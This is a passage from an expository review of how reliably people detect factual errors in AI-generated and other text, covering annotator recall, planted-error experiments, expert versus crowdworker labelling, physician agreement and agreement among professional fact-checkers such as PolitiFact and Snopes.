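Majority voting removes most false alarms but, as the earlier example showed, makes low recall even lower. If three annotators each catch 21% of errors independently, the probability that at least two of them catch a given error is:

3 × 0.21² × 0.79 + 0.21³ ≈ 0.11

The probability that at least one of the three annotators catches the error is 1 − 0.79³, or about 0.51. The table also includes false alarms, at 1.5% of correct sections per annotator, and the error rate a study would report if 20% of the sections actually contained an error.

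| Rule for counting an error | Errors caught | Correct sections flagged | Reported rate (true rate 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator's label | 21% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| Majority of three | 11% | 0.07% | 2.3% |
| Any one of three | 51% | 4.4% | 13.7% |
| Majority of five | 7% | under 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Any one of five | 69% | 7.3% | 19.7% |

A majority vote of five annotators catches fewer errors than a majority vote of three. Counting everything that at least one of the five flags gives an error rate close to the true one, but partly by luck, because nearly a third of the flags are false alarms, which offset the errors that all five missed.

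Real annotators will do somewhat worse than the table when any single flag counts, because they share blind spots.

With several annotators, it is better to send every flag to a reviewer, as Cecil and Freedman did, because the annotators then only need to find possible errors. The LLM judge could not have replaced the annotators, because it missed some errors they had caught.

### Experiments with planted errors

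When researchers insert errors into a text, they know how many they added, so they can measure recall on those errors without relying on a reviewer's opinion. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports one of the largest such experiments, with 607 peer reviewers at the medical journal BMJ. Over the course of the study, each reviewer received the same three papers, each containing nine major and five minor methodological errors that the researchers had inserted.

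The reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. They did worse on the minor errors, reporting an average of between 0.85 and 1.09 of the five, according to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022).

These figures probably understate what the reviewers could have found. A peer reviewer's job is to advise an editor, and Houghton points out that some recommended rejection before they had listed every error. However, stopping early cannot fully explain the missed errors, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors. Reviewers most often reported biased randomisation, a flawed way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with under 40% of the others.

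In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on code at OpenAI. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors reviewed the result. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. They could run the code and consult manuals, but they still caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model the team had trained to write critiques.

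The team asked the contractors who inserted the bugs to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, so the design did not favour the models. CriticGPT reported some bugs that did not exist, but contractors who worked with it invented fewer problems than it did alone. The model also identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training tasks that annotators had rated "flawless", and most of those tasks did not involve code.

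People did better on short summaries. To test their GenAudit tool, Krishna and colleagues had a language model insert errors into summaries of BBC news articles, and gave people three minutes to find the errors in each one. People found 62.2% of the erroneous words on their own and 79.4% with the tool, which suggested corrections and highlighted evidence in the article.

The 62.2% is closer to a best case than to a typical result. The team recruited 23 candidates and kept the four who did best on a trial of the same task. These four knew they were looking for errors, had a single article to check against, and read summaries that almost certainly contained errors, but they still missed over a third of the erroneous words.

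| Experiment | Text | Reviewers | Share of planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues | Medical research papers | BMJ peer reviewers | About 30% of major errors |
| Krishna and colleagues (GenAudit) | News summaries | Best four of 23 candidates | 62% of erroneous words |

Huang and colleagues' DeepFact annotators caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors when they worked alone, a range similar to the GenAudit group's. These figures are all higher than 21%, but the people in these experiments had either fewer places to look or more errors to find than someone reading a long chatbot answer.

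### Information that is missing

*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from conversations, explains that clinicians may find omissions particularly difficult to spot because they have to know or work out what should have been there, whereas a false statement gives them something to doubt.

The available figures for doctors are second-hand but fit that explanation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed text without seeing the source document and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. The paper adds that people scored higher in other studies with easier tasks.

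AI reviewers also have difficulty noticing missing text. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing or deleting text. Together, the AI systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. One of these deletions removed a paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged its absence.

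Pooling flags from people and a model, as in MDHJudgments, may therefore recover few omissions.

### Why annotators miss errors

Researchers have suggested several causes, but they have tested few of them separately.

The MDHJudgments data suggest that **lack of knowledge**, the most obvious explanation for missed errors, cannot be the main one for people with medical training. The medical professionals among the first-pass annotators caught only 12% of the errors. The doctors who reviewed the pool found an error in 65% of cases at first reading, from memory, and said that they needed to do research in only 12%. The two groups were different people, and the second had been told that someone had objected. But if the knowledge needed to recognise most of these errors had been rare among medical professionals, the reviewers would have said much more often that they needed to do research.

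The main difference may have been that reviewers saw a few short excerpts at a time, while first-pass annotators worked through whole answers. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues' annotators were 93% accurate on individual clauses, which also suggests that judging a statement someone has singled out is much easier than finding the statement that needs checking.

Effort also seems to matter. McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' reviews to find out why they had done worse than the models. They ranked the small number of comments as the main reason, followed by gaps in knowledge (for instance, about a particular software library) and then the difficulty of the bugs. This ranking is the researchers' judgement, not an experimental result.

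**Time** is a plausible cause of missed errors, but none of these studies varied it. Krishna and colleagues fixed the limit at three minutes because they expected people to find more errors if they had longer. But the programmers still missed errors with 50 minutes per example. More time may help only people who use it to keep searching.

The effect of fatigue is also untested. Cecil and Freedman limited how many tasks a reviewer could do in one batch to reduce fatigue, but they state that their design cannot separate slips caused by fatigue from real disagreement. A simple test would plant the same errors early in some annotators' sessions and late in others'.

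**Rare errors** could lower recall if annotators who seldom find any stop looking carefully. The MDHJudgments guidelines may have encouraged this by telling annotators to expect many, if not most, sections to be accurate. The planted-error experiments cannot test this effect because researchers deliberately made errors common. The GenAudit team, for example, inserted errors because most of the summaries would otherwise have contained none. Rarity is unlikely to be the only reason errors are missed, since the BMJ reviewers missed most of the errors in papers that contained 14 of them. To measure its effect, researchers would have to show two groups the same errors and vary only the amount of correct text around them.

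A popular explanation for why people trust chatbots is that fluent, confident text may seem more reliable than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This fits the explanation because misheard words often produce sentences that look wrong, whereas a language model's mistakes usually read as smoothly as the rest of its text. However, speech recognition notes differ from notes written by language models in many other ways, so the result is only a hint.

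Training is the only remedy in this group tested in a randomised trial. Schroter and colleagues assigned reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or neither, and found only a slight effect on how many errors they detected. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, also concludes that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors. These were short courses for peer reviewers, so longer training with feedback on each missed error might help more. The GenAudit tool produced a larger gain, of 17 percentage points, but it both marked suspect words and proposed corrections, so the experiment cannot show whether people had missed errors because they lacked attention or because they lacked information.

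### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

A planted-error experiment measures annotators' recall only for the planted errors, which can be harder or easier to find than the errors a model makes by itself.

McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs inserted for the OpenAI experiment were, on average, harder to catch and more severe than bugs that ChatGPT had produced and a contractor had already noticed. The comparison is biased, as they acknowledge, because a natural bug could enter their collection only if a person had already caught it. Any set of known natural errors leaves out the ones that everybody missed, so it will look easier than the full range.

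In clinical text the difference goes the other way, at least for software. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that the same LLM judge scored 0.939 on false statements the researchers constructed and 0.827 on errors physicians curated. The constructed notes each had one planted error, while real notes often have several, and planted errors tend to be cleaner. It is unknown whether people show the same gap.

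*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in real randomised trials. That is lower than the roughly 30% of planted errors that reviewers caught in the BMJ papers. The comparison is rough, because a reporting deficiency is a different kind of problem from a flawed method and is often an omission.

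To match planted errors to natural ones, experimenters would need to know what natural errors are like, which depends on who counts them. *One note in three* (2026) examines notes drafted by three AI products that listen to medical consultations. Between 28% and 97% of the notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard applied. Omissions made up 23% of the errors in this audit and between 54% and 86% in other published audits, so an experimenter could defend almost any share in that range as realistic.

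When estimating a hallucination rate, it is safer to measure annotators' recall on the outputs being studied. The easiest way is to have a careful reviewer check a random sample of the sections that nobody flagged. Suppose annotators flag 5% of sections with a precision of 87%, and the reviewer finds errors in 30 of 200 unflagged sections. The correctly flagged sections make up 4.4% of the total and the missed ones about 14%, so the true rate is near 19% and the annotators' recall is about 23%. With a sample of 200, sampling error alone means recall could be anywhere from about 18% to 30%. Any errors the reviewer misses would also make the recall estimate too high.

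## Whether domain experts label better than crowdworkers

Checking the sections that nobody flagged helps only if the reviewer can recognise an error. Researchers who can afford it therefore often hire domain experts, people with formal training or professional experience in the subject. The usual cheaper choice is crowdworkers, whom researchers hire through online platforms for short tasks. Studies that compare the two groups use the word "expert" for at least three abilities:

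- knowing the subject, as a cardiologist knows heart drugs
- knowing how to check facts, which includes finding sources and judging how far to trust them
- knowing the labelling task, which comes from studying the guidelines and practising with feedback

Few people have all the skills that labeling factual errors requires. A cardiologist who has not studied the guidelines may mark a missing detail as an error when the task covers only false statements. A well-trained annotator without medical training may follow the guidelines exactly and still accept a false claim about beta blockers.

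### Crowds and experts on news summaries

The best-known comparisons are several years old and concern news summaries. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) paid untrained crowdworkers $0.20 to judge every sentence of a summary against its article. The "experts" were two annotators from the researchers' laboratory, who labelled 140 sentences. The team used the MACE model to combine the crowdworkers' labels. With three workers per sentence, agreement with the laboratory's labels reached a kappa of 0.65. It levelled off at 0.74 with nine workers, although the team collected up to 14 labels per sentence.

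Pagnoni and colleagues reported a much higher kappa for FRANK, 0.86 between the majority of three crowdworkers and one expert on 201 items. Their workers completed tutorials with feedback before the entry test and earned 50% more than the average American minimum wage, plus bonuses for doing well on planted errors. The researchers credit their interface and protocol for the improvement.

Training probably helped, but some of the gap may come from how common errors were. Between 8% and 26% of the summaries that Falke and colleagues tested contained an error, depending on the system, compared with 60% in FRANK. If 10% of the sentences in the 2019 comparison were wrong and 30% of those in FRANK's, a kappa of 0.65 in the first and 0.86 in the second would both mean that crowd and experts disagreed on about 6% of sentences.

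In *SummEval* (2020), crowdworkers and experts rated summaries on factual consistency and three other qualities. The correlation between the two groups' average scores for each summary was close to zero. The crowdworkers agreed with each other slightly more (alpha 0.49) than the experts did at first (0.41). The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 after they rechecked scores that were far apart, but they could see each other's scores while doing so.

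| Study | Crowdworkers | Experts | Crowd compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falke and colleagues | Three to 14, untrained | Two laboratory annotators | Kappa 0.65 with three workers, 0.74 with nine |
| Pagnoni and colleagues (FRANK) | Three, trained and tested | One expert | Kappa 0.86 |
| *SummEval* | Five, with good platform records | Three people who had written about summarisation | Correlation close to 0 |

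The form of the question probably explains much of the SummEval result. FRANK's workers answered yes or no for each sentence, whereas SummEval's rated whole summaries on a scale. That format also gave unreliable results when Tang and colleagues tested it on the same news collection. In addition, SummEval's experts gave most summaries the top score for consistency, which left little variation to correlate with.

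None of these studies tests subject knowledge, because the annotators had the article in front of them and the experts' advantage was familiarity with summarisation or with the task. The studies suggest that trained crowdworkers can match such experts when the evidence is supplied and the question is narrow, but little can be inferred from these results about medicine or law.

### Differences between crowdworkers

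Later work shows that the term "crowdworker" covers very different kinds of annotators. To judge factual consistency, Nahum and colleagues deliberately hired workers with minimal qualifications and no training. The workers had to explain each answer, and the team rejected clearly invalid work, but the workers' Fleiss's kappa on 400 texts was still only 0.07. On the disputed texts it was about zero, whereas two of the researchers, labelling separately, reached 0.49. FRANK's trained workers, hired on the same platform, had reached 0.58 on their own task.

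Workers who completed more of the texts were more accurate, so practice or persistence seems to matter. Nahum and colleagues also warn that crowdworkers increasingly use language models for help, so some of the labels a researcher pays humans for may come from a model.

Attention may matter as much as subject knowledge. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified texts from 14 political science studies and had 165 crowdworkers and 13 language models do the same, all using the same written rules. The researchers, three PhD students, agreed with recent models about as often as with each other, but substantially less often with the crowdworkers. They were not specialists in all 14 topics, so subject knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole gap. They had expected crowdworkers to do worse because they have less incentive to concentrate.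 When the researchers clarified a vague set of rules, agreement rose among the humans and between humans and models. These tasks did not involve factual errors, but careless reading would harm fact-checking too.

Careless work also raises the price of crowdworkers' labels. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tests whether people can tell if "they" refers to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers, which raised the price of 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33. Labels from local students cost $68.75 per 100, and the students were more accurate than crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English.

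### What experts cost and how far they agree

*EXPERTQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of the expert studies. Its 484 participants came from 26 countries, and each had formal education in a field and at least three years of work in it. They wrote questions from their fields, such as how to stage and treat a particular oesophageal cancer, and then judged AI answers to their own questions. They rated each sentence's factual accuracy, cited evidence and several other properties, and then corrected the text.

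The experts took an average of 13.8 minutes per question and answer, and earned $15 an hour plus bonuses if they needed longer. Answers had about six sentences, so each sentence took roughly two and a half minutes and cost roughly 60 cents. Nine untrained workers at the 2019 rate of $0.20 per summary would cost about 64 cents per sentence. Expert labels are therefore not always more expensive, although these experts had little time for research. They called just over half of the claims "definitely correct", and the researchers suggest that it is hard to be more certain in a short time.

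In other studies, annotators spent more time on each text. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, had two "medical experts" mark unsupported statements in summaries of hospital stays. Both were sixth-year medical students who worked in a hospital and were co-authors of the paper. After practising on 12 examples, each spent 20 hours marking 100 machine-written summaries and another four hours settling disagreements.

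Only 59% of the marks were found by both students, but that figure understates their agreement. If the final 114 marks include everything that either student found, each student found about 91 on average, and the other also marked about three-quarters of those. Even so, two people with similar training missed different things in texts of only 100 to 165 words.

For *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*, Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023) hired people with medical training through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Three of them compared summaries of 100 clinical trials with the original abstracts, taking 15 to 20 minutes per trial. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.59. The team paid the three workers just over $3,700 in total and says the cost limited how many annotators it could hire.

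Experienced fact-checkers can agree well without being specialists in the topic. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two people with master's degrees in computer science and experience in fact-checking audited 20 records of AI agents doing research. They judged about 8,800 small units, mostly claims and actions, and agreed with a kappa of 0.83.

| Study | Annotators | Time | Agreement |
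|---|---|---|---|
| Malaviya and colleagues | One expert per answer | 14 minutes per question and answer | Over 85% for most labels, in a check by the researchers |
| Hegselmann and colleagues | Two medical students | 12 minutes per summary, plus discussion | Both found 59% of the marks |
| Shaib and colleagues | Three people with medical training | 15 to 20 minutes per trial | Kappa 0.59 |
| *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* | Two people with fact-checking experience | 10 to 20 seconds per unit | Kappa 0.83 |

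The rows differ greatly in time as well as in agreement. A unit that takes 15 seconds to judge is probably simple, so the last row does not show that fact-checkers would agree with one another more than doctors would on medical summaries.

### Agreement among physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, has far more expert labels. Physicians judged whether chatbot responses to health questions met set criteria, such as referring an emergency to a doctor. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Physicians who judged the same response against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion to be met 77% of the time, so they would often agree by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, is about 0.4.

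Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, so the data do not support blaming the disagreement on a few strict or careless physicians. Removing the votes of the seven outliers found in the analysis lowered the rate of disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Physician and criterion together left 82% of the variation unexplained.

Missing context and ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds that labelers disagreed, while real uncertainty in medical knowledge had no detectable effect. More complete test conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, because missing context accounts for about 3% of the variation.

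Three language models classified about 70% of the criteria as normative, meaning they concern what a good response should do, so these figures should not be read as disagreement about facts. When the question is narrower, people with medical training can agree closely. For *ClinHallu* (2026), two evaluators with medical backgrounds labelled answers and reasoning by medical AI models. Their kappa was 0.92 on whether the answer was correct and between 0.82 and 0.86 on whether each of three stages of the reasoning contained a hallucination.

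Disagreement among physicians also limits what their labels can show about a model. *MeditronFO* (2026) scores the model Gemma-4-31B against the HealthBench physicians, and each physician against colleagues who judged the same case. On macro F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, the model scored 0.70 and the physicians 0.67. The model predicts a physician's label slightly better than another physician does, but this does not show whose judgment of the response is correct.

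### Why experts make mistakes

Experts often work from memory, which is fast and usually reliable for common questions, but knowledge goes out of date and a familiar-sounding number is easy to accept. ExpertQA also asked experts for challenging questions that they had come across at work or were curious about. Some probably did not know the answer when they asked, so their advantage was in judging sources rather than remembering facts, but two and a half minutes per sentence left little time to judge sources.

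Experts' fields are also narrower than their job titles suggest. Huang and colleagues warn that even a slight shift in topic can make a claim much harder to verify. The PhD students in their study missed many planted errors even in areas where they had published. HealthBench provides a weak test of the same idea. Physicians disagreed about as often inside their apparent specialty as outside it, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer specialties from the cases each physician had judged, and they caution that they could have missed a real effect.

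The most common problem may be that nobody checks the expert. Huang and colleagues note that recent benchmarks typically use one or two experts per item. With only one, readers can't distinguish a slip from a considered judgement. Malaviya and colleagues did check their experts' labels on 120 questions in engineering and medicine, and agreed with most types of label over 85% of the time. But they could see the labels they were checking, and agreeing with a label is easier than producing one independently. In the DeepFact audit, experts who relabelled disputed ExpertQA claims blind overturned almost all of the original labels.

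### Medical judgement and published sources

A doctor and a fact-checker can disagree about a claim because they apply different standards. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a six-week-old baby with a temperature of 38.5°C, and it replies that most fevers in children pass within a few days. A fact-checker can find reliable pages that support that sentence, but a paediatrician would reject it as an answer because a fever at that age needs urgent medical attention. The fact-checker may do better on a drug dose, since the doctor may accept a figure that was right when they trained, while the fact-checker finds that the manufacturer has since lowered it.

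Doctors and fact-checkers in Cecil and Freedman's medical study gave the same verdict on 73% of the disputed sections. In 18% only the doctors found an error, and in 9% only the fact-checkers did. Some of these differences are reviewers' mistakes, since reviewers of the same kind also disagreed with each other, but a researcher who hired only doctors would have ended up with a different set of errors from one who hired only fact-checkers.

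Hegselmann and colleagues show that a strict source standard can depart far from medical judgement. Their students also checked 100 doctor-written summaries, using only one section of the hospital record as evidence about the patient. They marked 286 statements as unsupported, compared with 114 in the machine-written summaries. The researchers stress that most of the 286 should not count as errors, because a doctor may know things about a patient that are recorded elsewhere or not at all. An "unsupported" label is therefore a less reliable sign of error in a doctor's summary than in a model's.

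A study should therefore state which standard its experts applied. If it asks physicians "Is this true?" without saying whether to look up the answer, each will decide for themselves.

### When to pay for an expert

Whether a claim needs an expert depends on what stands between the annotator and the answer.

| Type of claim | Example | What the annotator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stated directly in a supplied text | A summary gives the date of a trial | Training on the task and careful reading |
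| Stated directly in a public source | A law came into force in 2019 | Skill in searching, and time |
| Technical wording in both the claim and the source | A drug lowered the hazard ratio for relapse | Enough subject knowledge to read both |
| A conclusion from several sources | A treatment works for most patients | Expert judgement of the evidence |
| Advice for a particular person | This patient can wait a week | Expert judgement, preferably from more than one person |

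Shaib and colleagues show why conclusions drawn from several sources are hard to check. They asked GPT-3 to combine the results of several trials of the same treatment. Annotators found that the trial summaries it was given supported most of its conclusions, but more than half of the conclusions disagreed with those that specialists had written for published reviews. GPT-3 tended to present treatments as beneficial where the specialists were more cautious. An annotator who checked each statement against the trial summaries could have marked many of these conclusions as correct.

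For the simpler claims, several trained non-experts may be better value than one expert. Suppose that one expert costs as much as three non-experts. The expert catches 60% of all errors. Each non-expert catches 40% of the errors that anyone could find with good evidence, but only 5% of those that require subject knowledge. If the non-experts miss errors independently, the results are:

| Errors caught | One expert | Three non-experts, any flag counts | Three non-experts, majority vote |
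|---|---|---|---|
| Errors anyone could find | 60% | 78% | 35% |
| Errors that require subject knowledge | 60% | 14% | 1% |

If every flag counts, the three non-experts catch more errors than the expert when at least 71% of the errors are ones anyone could find. They also raise more false alarms, so someone has to review their flags, which adds to the cost. With a majority vote, the expert does better on both kinds of error. The percentages are invented, and non-experts who share a blind spot would do worse, but the pattern should hold whenever subject knowledge makes a large difference.

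An annotation project can use both experts and non-experts. Trained non-experts can check names, dates and quotations, collect evidence for the other claims, and pass anything they doubt or don't understand to experts. The experts can then concentrate on claims that require judgement. They should also review a random sample of what the non-experts accepted.

If the budget allows only one expert per claim, it is still worth paying a second to label a random tenth of the claims without seeing the first expert's labels. This adds about 10% to the labelling cost and gives readers an estimate of how much the labels depend on which expert was hired.

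## Whether professional fact-checkers agree on the same claims

Professional fact-checkers check claims for a living, while most annotators do it for only a few hours. At organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes in the United States, they choose a public claim, look for primary sources, interview experts and go through an editorial process. One verdict takes hours or days, according to Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*. If professionals with this much time and support disagree about a claim, annotators who have a few minutes for it are unlikely to settle it.

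Researchers also use fact-checkers' verdicts directly as gold labels. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored 15 language models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. Such a test treats one organisation's rating as the right answer, so its value depends partly on whether another organisation would have given the same rating.

### The dispute over method

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) argued that fact-checkers' methods could not support their verdicts. They objected that fact-checkers gave one verdict to statements containing several facts and rated predictions. They thought these practices rested on a mistaken assumption that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for real political debate. Their objection to single verdicts resembles Min and colleagues' reason for splitting biographies into atomic facts.

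Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn examples from outlets that don't check facts regularly, and had measured nothing. Amazeen's own measurement, as described in Ballotpedia's *Academic studies of political fact-checking*, covered claims in campaign advertisements from 2008 and 2012 that at least two of FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker had checked. Amazeen put claims rated true in one group and claims with any degree of falsehood in the other. Every pair of organisations agreed at least 95% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.66.

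Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain the agreement as easily as shared access to the truth could. He also pointed out that the sample contained very few "true" ratings, so the fact-checkers would have agreed almost regardless of their reasoning.

The published data show that the organisations recognised the same deceptive advertisements, but are a weak test of whether they would have cleared the same honest ones. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* lists 150 claims for the two elections, and its percentages imply about three disagreements. If the alpha of 0.66 applies to all 150 claims, only about 3% of the verdicts were "true", and the organisations agreed that a claim was true about three times.

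### Two scales, several levels of agreement

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact and the Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. Two people read the titles of 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 Fact Checker articles and found 77 statements that both organisations had checked. The organisations agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the "Half True" to "Mostly False" range.

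An earlier version of the paper had attracted attention. In its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), Lim gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 and called this much too low for social science. Lim also reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings". Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, checked the underlying table and found no claim that one organisation had rated true and the other false. The opposite ratings appeared only after Lim had reduced both rating scales to two categories.

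PolitiFact rates claims "True", "Mostly True", "Half True", "Mostly False" or "False", with "Pants on Fire" for ridiculous falsehoods. The Fact Checker gives a Geppetto Checkmark to true statements and one to four Pinocchios to the rest. PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, told Poynter that One Pinocchio could mean "Mostly True" or "Half True", and Two Pinocchios could mean "Half True" or "Mostly False". The obvious way to align the scales, matching them in order and counting "Pants on Fire" as "False", allows only the first meaning in each case.

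Suppose both organisations check the same ten claims. The last three columns show whether each pair of ratings counts as agreement if a researcher aligns the ranks in order, accepts Holan's overlaps, or splits each scale in two below "Half True" and Two Pinocchios, as Lim's early version did.

| PolitiFact | Fact Checker | Claims | In order | With overlaps | Split in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
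| True | Geppetto Checkmark | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mostly True | One Pinocchio | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Half True | Two Pinocchios | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False | Four Pinocchios | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Half True | One Pinocchio | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mostly False | Two Pinocchios | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Half True | Three Pinocchios | 1 | No | No | No |
| Mostly False | Four Pinocchios | 1 | No | No | Yes |
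| **Agreement** | | 10 | 50% | 80% | 70% |

The agreement rate for the same verdicts depends on how they are compared. Counting "Half True" and Two Pinocchios as false would raise it from 70% to 90%. Separating only fully true claims from all others, as Amazeen did, would raise it to 100%, and so would aligning the two scales in rank order and counting neighbouring ratings as a match.

In Lim's data, Poynter counted 15 conflicts under the two-way split. Seven were between neighbouring ratings, such as "Mostly False" and Two Pinocchios. The other eight must have been two or three ranks apart, so the choice of dividing line explains only about half of them.

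Whether neighbouring verdicts should count as agreement depends on what the labels are for. A reader deciding how far to trust a politician loses little if one organisation writes "Half True" and another "Mostly False". But a researcher who needs yes-or-no labels to test an error detector has to choose a cutoff, and many of the disagreements in Lim's data were close to it. Graded labels for AI output have the same problem.

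*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) later compared the same two organisations' ratings of statements that Donald Trump made during his first term as president. It also found more agreement on whether a statement was false than on how false it was. On the 109 statements with usable ratings from both, the severity ratings had a correlation of 0.45. When Trump claimed to have won awards for environmental protection, the Post gave the claim four Pinocchios, while PolitiFact rated it "Half True" because he had received a personal award for donating land.

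The researchers describe agreement on basic truth or falsity as nearly complete, but their main comparison could hardly have found disagreement. The Post's database contained only statements the Post considered false or misleading, and the researchers matched these with PolitiFact statements rated "Half True" or worse. They also searched the database for 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated "True" or "Mostly True", and found one. A statement could be missing because the Post considered it true or because the Post never checked it.

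### Matching claims by software

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, ran a much larger comparison, using 11,639 articles from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact published between January 2016 and August 2022. Software paired claims whose wording was similar enough and found a PolitiFact match for 749 Snopes claims. The two organisations had given the same rating in 521 of these pairs (69.6%). The researchers then read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed.

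| Reason for different ratings | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more categories | 98 | Snopes can label an item "Miscaptioned" or "Satire" |
| Different focus | 59 | Both found that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise, but PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" because their office budgets had grown |
| Not the same claim | 57 | Snopes checked whether five people died in the Capitol riot, and PolitiFact whether only one did |
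| Different dates | 13 | Snopes called a rumour about the rapper DMX "Unproven", and PolitiFact called it "False" three days later |
| Contradiction | 1 | The organisations read "anyone" differently in a column by Ben Carson about voter fraud |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the two organisations contradicted each other once in 749 claims. They reach that figure by treating every other difference as superficial. Excluding the 57 mismatched pairs leaves 692, of which 75% have identical ratings. Counting differences in categories and dates as agreement raises the figure to 91%, and counting differences in focus as well raises it to 99.9%. I think 91% is the fairest summary, because in the pay-rise case the organisations disagreed about how much the office budgets mattered to the verdict.

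The software may also have inflated agreement. When the researchers tested it on Lim's hand-matched data, only 75% of the pairs it proposed were real matches. At that rate, about 187 of the 749 pairs would be mismatched, but they found only 57 because they reread only the pairs with different ratings. About 130 of the 521 agreements could therefore concern different claims that happened to receive the same rating. This estimate is rough, since Lim's data covered only candidates' statements, but rereading a sample of the agreements would have tested it.

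The studies therefore report very different figures without necessarily contradicting each other.

| Study | How researchers matched claims | How they compared ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazeen | Same claim in campaign advertisements | True against any degree of falsehood | At least 95% for every pair |
| Lim, early version | By hand | Each scale split in two | About 79% |
| Markowitz and colleagues | By hand, from phrases, dates and topics | Severity ratings | Correlation of 0.45 |
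| Lee and colleagues | By software | Original ratings | 70% |
| Lee and colleagues | By software, then by hand where ratings differed | Only contradictions count | 99.9% |

### Which claims fact-checkers choose

All these comparisons depend on the few claims that two organisations both chose to check. The 749 matched claims make up 6.4% of Snopes's articles, and 6.7% of PolitiFact's articles had a match at Snopes. According to Lim's abstract, PolitiFact and the Fact Checker both checked one statement in ten. The 77 statements they share are 6.5% of PolitiFact's articles but 24% of the Fact Checker's, so the percentage depends on whose articles form the total.

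Fact-checkers' choices of claims overlap more when one organisation tries to check everything. The Washington Post tried to catalogue all of Trump's false and misleading statements and recorded more than 30,000. Markowitz and colleagues found 77% of PolitiFact's 513 relevant statements in that collection. Of a random sample of 100 PolitiFact statements about or by Trump, FactCheck.org had checked 21 and Snopes eight, and they never disagreed with PolitiFact on whether a statement was true.

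Fact-checkers normally look for claims that seem wrong. PolitiFact considers whether a statement is verifiable, significant, likely to spread and possibly misleading. FactCheck.org usually stops work once a claim appears to be true. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that only 8% of the verdicts in a collection of 118,112 claims from 39 organisations were "true", although about half of the social media posts that users had questioned were accurate. Two organisations that each rated a random 8% of claims "true" would agree 85% of the time on whether a claim was true.

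The shared claims may also be clearer than the rest. Several organisations are likely to check a plainly false rumour that spreads widely, while a vague statement may interest only one. The Trump data offer some support for this, since the Post's collection contained about 80% of the statements that PolitiFact had rated "Mostly False" or worse, but only 65% of those rated "Half True". Part of the gap may arise because the collection left out statements that deserved just one Pinocchio.

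Fact-checking organisations may not examine the same questions when they cover broad political topics. In *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (2015), Marietta, Barker and Bowser compared three fact-checking sites on climate change, racism and the national debt, and found substantial differences in both the questions the sites asked and the answers they gave. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the sites agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact assessed the influence of racism.

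Opportunities to compare professional fact-checkers on the same claims are becoming rarer. In *Three times as many fact-checking projects stopped as started in 2025*, Ryan (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026, down from 464 in 2024.

### Fact-checkers who receive the same articles

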